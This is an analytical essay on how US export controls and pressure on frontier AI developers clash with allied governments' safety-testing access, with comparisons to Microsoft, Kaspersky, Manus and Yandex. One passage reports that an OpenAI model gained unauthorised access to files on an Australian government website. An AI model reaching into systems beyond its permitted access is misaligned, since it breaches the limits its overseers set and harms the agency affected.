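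The end of the September restriction is better evidence of allied influence than anything that happened in June. Washington refused Britain's request for an exemption from the export order, but it dropped the September restriction within three weeks of the public learning about it. Britain had something to offer this time, because its institute is better funded than the American one and has worked with these developers for years. Still, no American official has said why the policy changed, and the government's own tests of the September models may have ended. Two days before the *Telegraph*'s report, Trump's new AI task force had also said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, which would give officials another source of information about dangerous models.

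Britain also regained only its own access. It did not persuade Washington to withdraw any penalty against Anthropic or OpenAI. Narayan was cautious about how long the access would last, warning that a country relying on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

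### Europe's legal demands

Britain can only ask a developer for a model, whereas the EU can demand documents and evaluate models under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Whether American rules would stop a developer from answering the Commission depends on the form of the American objection. The June executive order is voluntary, so it provides no legal excuse. OpenAI would still owe the documents even if it told the Commission that the White House would prefer it to wait.

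An export order is a more serious obstacle. Lutnick's letter would have made it a crime in the United States to let the Commission's foreign experts use Fable 5, but refusing them could have led to a fine in Europe. Written answers are less likely to cause a conflict. Export law might cover details of how a developer trained a model, but it would rarely cover a summary of the developer's safety tests or its plans for dealing with risks. A developer probably couldn't share classified findings from the American review, but it could share its own results.

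Anthropic could argue that the AI Act doesn't apply to Mythos 5.1, because the Act covers models that a company puts on the European market and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. But the publicly available Fable 5.1 is the same underlying model with more safeguards, as Ticong explains. The Commission could examine most of what interests it through Fable 5.1, without asking for Mythos.

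In practice, the EU obtained Mythos 5 by negotiating. The day after the June controls ended, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic about access to Mythos, but insisted that European legislation was "not up for negotiation" (Axios, *Trump puts allies on notice*). The Commission was seeking this access a month before it would be able to fine Anthropic.

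Anthropic gave each side part of what it wanted. European testers got a capable model, but only American organisations got its more capable successor, Mythos 5.1. If the Commission had demanded Mythos 5.1 under the law, Anthropic would have found it harder to refuse without risking a fine.

### Singapore and Australia

Anthropic avoids this problem in its October memorandum with Singapore by promising less. The memorandum covers testing and evaluation, but Michael Sellitto, the company's head of policy for the region, said it gives Singapore no priority access before a model's commercial release, according to The Business Times. Washington can therefore review a model first, for as long as it likes, without putting Anthropic in breach of the agreement. Singapore still gets some help from Anthropic, which held a session that week with the country's AI Safety Institute to train officials and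 people from civil society in evaluating models.

Google DeepMind has less flexibility in Britain, where it promised testers priority access to its frontier models for 36 months. The company can keep that promise if "priority" means ahead of the public, but the promise conflicts with the American executive order if British officials take the word to mean ahead of other governments. Narayan's announcement about Gemini 4 Argon confirms that AISI has the model, but not whether AISI had it before launch.

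Developers can't postpone reporting accidents as easily as testing. Sellitto said Anthropic would share information about incidents with governments "as quickly as we responsibly can", which leaves the company to judge what is responsible. A government harmed by an incident will want a firmer commitment.

Business Standard reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed in September that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website, one of the first known cases of an AI agent breaking into a public agency's systems. The Australian government needed to know which files the model had reached, who else could see them and whether anyone had closed the gap. It had good grounds to ask these questions, regardless of whether it had an agreement with OpenAI.

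American developers now have to report security incidents to Washington too, under the task force's October announcement. Usually they can tell both governments the same things. But American officials might want to keep a flaw secret until they have protected their own systems, while Australian officials would want to know about it at once. A developer that kept quiet at Washington's request could face angry customers and legislators in Australia, and the more business it had there, the more it could lose. Foreign business therefore makes a developer less dependent on Washington but also gives another government a way to punish it.

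### Promises to resist the host state

Some American companies have tried to reassure foreign customers by promising to fight their own government. Microsoft did so in its European Digital Commitments, published in April 2025 after Trump announced sweeping tariffs. As RUSI recounts, the company said it would go to court "in the unlikely event" that any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe.

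Microsoft said it would make this promise legally binding by putting it in its contracts with the European Commission and European national governments. Those governments could sue Microsoft if it complied with an order without challenging it in court. A private hospital or small company without such a clause would have a much weaker claim. Nobody could sue Microsoft merely for complying after it challenged the order and lost, since it promised only to litigate.

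The company also said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if it lost in court and had to suspend services. This may matter more to a customer than the lawsuit, because the partners might be able to keep the service running.

An early dispute showed that Washington can harm a European institution without giving the kind of order Microsoft has promised to resist. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, had lost access to his Microsoft email after Trump placed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had suspended its services to the court. The episode didn't test Microsoft's promise, because losing one official's account is much less serious than losing European cloud services in general.

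The promise would not have covered the June export controls either. If a European ministry had been using Fable 5 through Microsoft's cloud, Anthropic would have had to withdraw the model, but Microsoft would not have suspended any of its own services. For protection, the ministry would have needed a similar promise from Anthropic.

Such a promise might have made the June dispute worse. Anthropic settled it in 18 days by complying and negotiating, and a contract that obliged it to sue might have made officials less willing to settle. The company could have sued and negotiated at the same time, as it did with the Pentagon, but that dispute has lasted far longer.

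Copying Microsoft's Swiss backup would be harder still. An AI developer would have to deposit a model's weights with a European partner before any order arrived, because sending them afterwards could be illegal. The partner would also need enough computing power to run the model, and American officials might claim that export law still covered the weights. The deposit would also create another copy that could be stolen. Old models would be the safest to deposit, but the backup would then be less useful to customers who relied on the newest one.

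### Ways of managing the conflict

A developer could give every government the same access. The easiest way is to give none of them early access, in effect extending Singapore's terms to everyone. No ally could then complain of discrimination. But governments would lose the chance to find problems that developers could fix before launch, and Washington has made clear that it won't accept going without early access itself.

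The other way to treat governments equally is to let several test a model at once. In the example above, that saves 20 days. It also lets testers compare results, as the British and American institutes did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati official, told Axios that trusted partners should be part of the process so that countries apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". But someone has to decide who counts as trusted. Britain is an easier choice than the Emirates, and each added government increases the risk of a leak.

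Developers could instead rank governments openly, with the United States first, Britain second and others after them. Allies would at least know when to expect a model, and British officials wouldn't have had to guess why Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1. But the order would follow nationality, not testing skill. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. A ranking by nationality could therefore make the better testers start later or keep them from testing a model before launch.

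Governments near the bottom of the list would also have less reason to rely on the developer. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, wrote that any British AI strategy that depends on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". If British ministers agreed, they would probably spend more on domestic models or make access a condition of selling in Britain. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, already wants governments to make independent testing compulsory. That would strengthen AISI's claim to access, but the developer would then face conflicting laws instead of conflicting requests.

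Local hosting keeps customers' data in the country and gives the local government some hold over the service, but the government's testers don't need it to send prompts to a model. It may even make conflicts between governments' demands worse. If Anthropic runs its models in Virginia and the US Commerce Department orders it to cut off Singapore, a Singaporean court can do little about it. If the servers are in Singapore, the court could order local staff to keep them running, and Anthropic would have to choose which country's law to break.

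## What happened to other companies that sought protection abroad

Microsoft faced a similar conflict between 2013 and 2018, when American investigators demanded emails that it stored only in Ireland. Three other technology companies also tried to distance themselves from a government. Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, moved its customers' data to Switzerland. Manus, a Chinese AI start-up, moved to Singapore and sold itself to Meta. The Dutch parent of Yandex, the Russian search and advertising company, eventually sold everything it owned in Russia.

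Of the four companies, only Microsoft was simply resisting its own government. The other three suffered at least as much from being associated with their governments, because customers, investors or regulators in other countries had stopped trusting Russian or Chinese companies.

### Microsoft's emails in Dublin

In December 2013, U.S. federal agents investigating drug trafficking obtained a warrant for everything in one Microsoft customer's email account. Microsoft handed over the records it kept in the United States but asked a court to cancel the part of the warrant covering the emails, which were stored only in its Dublin data centre. The Supreme Court's *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018) recounts that two judges in New York ruled against the company, and the district court held it in contempt for not complying fully. In July 2016, an appeals court sided with Microsoft, ruling that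 the law behind the warrant didn't apply to emails stored abroad.

Brad Smith (2014), in *We're fighting the feds over your email*, explained that Microsoft's data centre served customers outside the United States. The company hadn't built it to keep emails from American police, but it turned out to work as a hedge. Smith, who led the company's legal fight, said he wanted governments to obtain customers' communications only through a valid legal process. He later said the whole industry had needed to react to Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance (The Irish Times, *Microsoft's Brad Smith talks privacy, Snowden and international law*). He was presumably thinking of foreign customers who had read those disclosures.

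The Irish government gave Microsoft limited help. In December 2014 it filed a brief with the appeals court, a legal move that *Government files supporting brief for Microsoft in US case* (The Irish Times) called rare. Ireland argued that foreign courts must respect its sovereignty whether or not it takes part in their proceedings. When the case reached the Supreme Court three years later, Ireland filed again but formally supported neither side, which The Irish Times described as a major departure from Ireland's earlier position.

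The second brief, by Ireland (2017), was neutral in form, but its last sentence proposed that the American court uphold Microsoft's victory. Ireland offered to deal with the request quickly under a 2001 treaty, which lets the police of one country ask the authorities of the other to collect evidence. It also volunteered a precedent that hurt Microsoft. Ireland's Supreme Court had found that it could order an Irish bank to produce records held at a branch on the Isle of Man, partly because the branch was not a separate company.

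Britain and the European Commission also filed briefs without taking a side, which was unusual. Eichensehr's *Microsoft, Ireland, and the Rest of the World* counts 68 briefs that foreign governments filed at the Supreme Court between its 1978 and 2013 terms, only four of which supported neither party. She adds that in disputes over whether American law applies abroad, foreign governments typically back the side that says it doesn't. Their caution in this case probably had to do with their own police, who also wanted data that American companies held in other countries.

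The justices never decided the case. On 23 March 2018, less than a month after they heard it, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires a provider to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" whether the data is inside or outside the United States. The government got a new warrant, and the court dismissed the case on 17 April because no dispute remained.

Microsoft accepted the CLOUD Act, which Smith (2018) called "a good compromise" in *Microsoft statement on the inclusion of the CLOUD Act*. According to Microsoft's *The CLOUD Act is an important step forward*, the company had said from the start that it wanted new legislation and international agreements. The Act also gave companies a way to challenge an order that conflicts with another country's law, according to the law firm Shearman & Sterling.

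The Dublin data centre therefore kept the emails from American agents for more than four years, and the dispute may have helped Microsoft get a law it could accept. That benefited the company and makes its later promise to go to court for its European customers more believable. But the government wanted one suspect's emails and wasn't trying to punish Microsoft, so the case tested the protection of a foreign asset less severely than an attempt to punish the company would have.

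### Kaspersky's move to Zurich

Kaspersky's trouble began in its foreign markets. In 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security told federal agencies to remove the company's products, and Congress then banned federal use of them. Western authorities accused the company of helping the Russian government spy on Kaspersky users. The company told the German broadcaster DW that moving to a neutral country would help it "rebuild trust".

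Kaspersky (2018) announced in May of that year that it would store and process data in Zurich from customers in Europe, North America and some Asian countries. It would also turn its source code into finished programs there and sign them before they went to customers. Outsiders would be able to read the source code at a "Transparency Center" and check that it matched the product, and an independent organisation would supervise the arrangement.

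Kaspersky offered more than most companies ever have. It reported that it had finished moving the data to two data centres in Zurich and was about to open its fifth review centre, in New Brunswick, Canada (Kaspersky, 2020).

Nine months later the US Justice Department asked the Commerce Department to investigate. After almost three years, Commerce banned Kaspersky from selling antivirus and cybersecurity products to Americans, the first time it had used its powers over foreign information technology in this way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) explains why Zurich made little difference. A Russian company still owned the rights to the software. Eugene Kaspersky, the founder and majority owner, lived in Russia, and much of the design and development took place there. The company didn't dispute that it had to comply with requests from the FSB, Russia's security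 service.

Officials were also unimpressed by the company's safeguards, because its leaders could change internal data policies whenever they liked and engineers could build a weakness into the code. Kaspersky offered to change its American operations and staffing, but the bureau thought this pointless as long as employees abroad, including in Russia, could still get into the systems. It also worried that Russia might order the company to hold back updates, which would leave American computers open to new viruses.

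The bureau could act only if the transactions involved property in which a foreign country or foreign national had an interest. It listed Kaspersky's storage of North American users' data in Switzerland among the facts that met this condition. Russian ownership of the software would surely have been enough by itself, but Kaspersky can't have wanted the move it paid for to help establish the bureau's authority.

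A British holding company did not protect Kaspersky either. The company, Kaspersky Labs Limited, owned the American subsidiary but had its headquarters in Moscow. The United States put it and two Russian firms in the group on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies listed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024) accused all three of having cooperated with Russian military and intelligence authorities, whereas the ban rested mainly on what Russia could make Kaspersky do. The Treasury also took measures against senior executives (Holland & Knight, 2024). Kaspersky began closing its American business on 20 July 2024 (International Trade Insights, 2024).

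The move to Zurich may have helped Kaspersky in other markets. The company reported 250,000 corporate clients in 2020, and the US government gave a figure of 270,000 when it announced the ban. That is an 8 per cent increase over a period in which Russia invaded Ukraine, though nobody knows how many of those clients cared about the move. Kaspersky now lists review centres in 13 cities, including Madrid, Rome, Seoul and Tokyo, but none in the United States or Canada.

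### Manus's move to Singapore

Manus launched its AI agent, which carries out tasks for users, in March 2025. The American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in May, and Manus then closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) describes the move as a way around American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI companies. If that is right, Manus moved mainly because of American policy and not to escape the Chinese government, though it soon ran into trouble with the Chinese government too.

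On 29 December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion. Liu (2026) reported in *China blocks Meta's acquisition of Chinese-founded AI startup Manus* that some people on Chinese social media called the sale "treacherous". Chinese regulators opened an investigation in January, and in March they barred two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, ordered the parties to cancel the deal. Meta replied that the deal had complied with the law.

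Meta had already completed the purchase and built Manus's technology into some of its products. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that a person briefed on Beijing's thinking told the *Financial Times* that a finished deal was hard to undo, so the order was mostly a warning to others and a source of leverage before a summit between Xi and Trump. But in August some of Manus's earlier investors, including the Chinese company Tencent, bought it back for $2 billion without Benchmark, its largest shareholder before the sale to Meta, according to Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026). Manus was independent again on 1 September, about four months after the order.

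By late September, Manus was hiring for a team to build products for the Chinese market, which it had left the year before, according to Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*. Global Times is Chinese state media and has an interest in reporting such a return, but the article cites the company's own post.

Accounts differ on how much of Manus had left China. Liu writes that the company moved its headquarters and most of its operations. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* cites a *New York Times* report that its development teams were still in Beijing and Wuhan at the time of the sale. If so, the order would be easier to understand, since China would have had the engineers as well as two founders within reach. But even if Liu is right, Manus had to give way despite being registered in Singapore, because China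 could stop its founders from leaving the country.

Singapore's government seems not to have intervened. None of these reports describes Singapore or the United States trying to reverse the order, although Singapore had lost a promising company and a large American technology company had lost an acquisition.

The order also affected companies that were not involved. *Beijing blocks US$2 billion sale of Singapore-based Manus to Meta* (Lim, 2026) reported that Beijing planned to stop Chinese technology companies from accepting American money without approval. Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, concluded that "if you start in China, you stay in China". Liu notes that ambitious founders might instead start their companies abroad, so that Beijing never has a claim on them.

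### Yandex's Dutch parent

Yandex was founded in the late 1990s, and its parent, Yandex N.V., was a Dutch company listed on Nasdaq. Many companies choose a Dutch parent for tax and corporate law reasons, so the structure alone is little evidence of what the founders feared. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the structure gave them a way to divide the company. American investors couldn't trade the shares because the business was so closely tied to Russia, and the parent spent about two years negotiating its exit from the country.

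In February 2024 Yandex N.V., the Dutch parent company, agreed to sell all its Russian businesses, and some in other countries, to a group of Russian buyers. Nebius' *YNV announces successful completion of the divestment of its Russia-based businesses* gives the terms. The deal valued the businesses at about $5.4 billion, and the parent received $2.8 billion in cash and 162.5 million of its own shares. The buyers made part of the last payment in Chinese yuan outside Russia, which suggests how hard it had become to move money between Russia and the West. The sale closed in two stages, in May and July, and the parent left the Moscow stock exchange on 10 July, as Interfax's *Netherlands-based Yandex N.V. exits capital of Russian Yandex* (2024) reported.

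The Kremlin had demanded a discount of at least 50 per cent. If the discount was exactly half, the businesses were worth $10.8 billion and the parent gave up $5.4 billion to leave. Russia could impose this without any authority over the Dutch company because the assets it was selling were in Russia.

The parent kept only four businesses, in cloud computing, data labelling, self-driving cars and education technology, with 1,300 employees between them. When the sale closed, its chairman, John Boynton, said that all connections with Russia "have now been severed". The company renamed itself Nebius and now rents out computing power for AI. It was still based in Amsterdam and listed on Nasdaq in June 2026, when it bought Eigen AI, which specialises in running AI models efficiently (Nebius, 2026).

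Of the four companies, Yandex's Dutch parent distanced itself the most from a hostile or discredited state, by giving up the business that had made Yandex famous.

### The four cases compared

| Company | Staff | Key assets | Legal seat | What foreign governments did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Mainly in the United States | Emails in Dublin, which the American company controlled | United States | Ireland, Britain and the European Commission filed court briefs |
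| Kaspersky | Several thousand, in Russia and other countries | Data in Zurich, software rights in Russia | Russia, with a British holding company run from Moscow | No reported help, and the United States banned it |
| Manus | Mostly in Singapore, or still partly in China, depending on the report | Technology that Chinese engineers built, later part of Meta's products | Singapore | No reported help |
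| Yandex | 1,300 with the Dutch parent after the sale, the rest with the Russian business | Main services in Russia, four smaller businesses with the parent | Netherlands | No reported help |

Where a company was legally based seems to have mattered least. Manus was a Singaporean company when China undid its sale, and Kaspersky's British holding company was so obviously run from Moscow that American officials treated it as Russian. The Dutch parent did benefit from being Dutch, since it could survive the sale, but it kept only businesses it could run without Russia.

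The location of data mattered more in Microsoft's case than in Kaspersky's because American agents wanted particular emails, which were stored in Dublin. With Kaspersky, officials in Washington were worried about the people who could access the data and write the software, most of whom answered to Russian law, and not about the data's location in itself. Before moving a server abroad to reassure someone, a company therefore needs to know whether the server's location is what worries them.

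Foreign governments did very little. Only Ireland acted early and openly, and it was defending its own jurisdiction. It would have had the same interest if the warrant had been addressed to Google. Britain's request for an exemption in June 2026 fits this pattern. Governments intervene when a dispute affects their own law or supplies, and a company can't count on them otherwise.

### What business research adds

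Most research on political risk is about foreign countries, but some of it asks whether companies go abroad to escape conditions at home. *Outward Foreign Direct Investment as Escape Response to Home Country Institutional Constraints* (Michael Witt and Arie Lewin, 2007) argues that they do. A company whose home country's institutions no longer suit it can lobby for change, put up with them, or invest abroad. Witt and Lewin expected companies to invest abroad for this reason more often in highly coordinated societies, where rules change slowly because many groups have to agree first.

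Their theory explains why a company might build up foreign business when it gradually becomes mismatched with its surroundings, but it doesn't address a president announcing a punishment on social media. A company's decision to invest abroad also doesn't show whether the investment would protect it in a fight. Moran's comparison of Kennecott and Anaconda is more relevant to that question, since Kennecott's foreign allies seem to have got it better terms but didn't save its mine.

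The best-known account of such bargaining is *Rival States, Rival Firms* (1991), by John Stopford, a business scholar, and Susan Strange, a scholar of international political economy. They argued that diplomacy had become triangular. Governments still bargained with one another, but also with companies, and companies bargained among themselves. Companies had real influence because states needed them to bring in investment and technology. Stopford and Strange did their fieldwork in Brazil, Kenya and Malaysia, so they were mostly describing foreign companies facing governments of moderate power. A developer in a dispute with the United States faces a much stronger government.

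Their triangle still helps show what a company can lose. Manus thought it was making an agreement with another company, Meta, but Beijing turned it into a matter between governments on the eve of a summit, and after that neither company had much say. As AI becomes more important to governments, they will more often trade a developer's interests for something else.

About two dozen technology firms, including Apple and Mozilla, supported Microsoft at the appeals court. They would all have faced the same demands for foreign data if Microsoft had lost. AI developers had a similar common interest in June 2026, since an order that treats using a model as an export could be aimed at any of them. Their interests overlapped less in the Pentagon dispute, where they were competing for the same work. Support from rivals may help a company more than support from a foreign ministry, but it depends on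 whether the rivals expect to face the same treatment.

### Hedges that never made the news

Four cases can't show how often foreign ties work, and they are a poor sample because of how they came to public attention. If a government leaves a company alone because of the company's foreign ties, for example by dropping a ban that an official had considered, there is usually no lawsuit, order or newspaper article.

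Public disputes alone can't show how often foreign ties protect companies, because they leave out the companies that officials decided not to challenge and those that gave in quietly. Suppose 100 companies build foreign ties because they fear their own governments. Twenty end up in a public dispute and 15 of those lose, so the ties fail in 75 per cent of the cases reported in newspapers. If the ties deterred officials from challenging 70 of the other 80 companies and ten gave in quietly, only 25 of the 100 failed. If ten were safe and 70 gave in quietly, 85 failed.

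Without records from inside governments, there is no good way to tell whether the hidden cases are mostly ones where the hedge worked or ones where the company gave in. A successful hedge naturally draws little attention, but giving in often goes unreported too. If a company drops a product after a phone call from a minister, both have good reason not to mention it.

Outsiders can at best compare companies that faced the same pressure but had different foreign ties, as Moran did. The June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI allow such a comparison. It is weak evidence against the view that foreign ties protect companies, because it involves only two companies.

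### What carries over to frontier AI

The Microsoft case is the closest parallel, because it involved the same state, the same courts and a similar legal question. Microsoft won in 2016 by arguing that Congress had never said the law applied abroad. Anthropic could make much the same argument about whether using a model counts as an export. But if the House's bill on remote access became law, a victory in court might last no longer than Microsoft's did.

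Kaspersky's experience should worry any developer that hopes to reassure foreign customers by running its models in their country. The customers' data stays there, but the developer's engineers in California still build each new model and decide who gets it. A European official who applied the reasoning the United States used against Kaspersky in 2024 to an American developer would ask who owns the model, where the people who can change it live, and whose orders they must obey. Anthropic's answers would be much the same as Kaspersky's, except that the government involved would be American rather than Russian. Foreign testing has the same weakness as Kaspersky's review centres, because it can establish what a product does now but not what a government will later order its maker to do.

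The fear that updates will be withheld also applies to AI. An antivirus program is nearly useless after a few weeks without updates. An AI model doesn't decay like that, so a customer could keep using an old one, but the customer would quickly fall behind competitors who got something better. European testers were in roughly this position with Mythos 5 in September 2026.

American courts would probably not let the government keep executives in the country to force them to cancel a sale, as happened with Manus. But the US government can already review foreign purchases of American companies, and the June order covered Anthropic's foreign employees wherever they were. A developer depends on a few hundred researchers, so anyone who can make it difficult for them to travel or work can put pressure on the company.

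Nebius is the most encouraging case for a developer that wants a real alternative, but also the hardest to copy. It could start again in Amsterdam because what it needed was available outside Russia. It was soon planning to invest more than $1 billion in European data centres and triple the capacity of its site in Finland, using technology from Nvidia, an American company over which Russia has no authority. A laboratory that left the United States would be trying to buy Nvidia's chips while the American government still had authority over the company.
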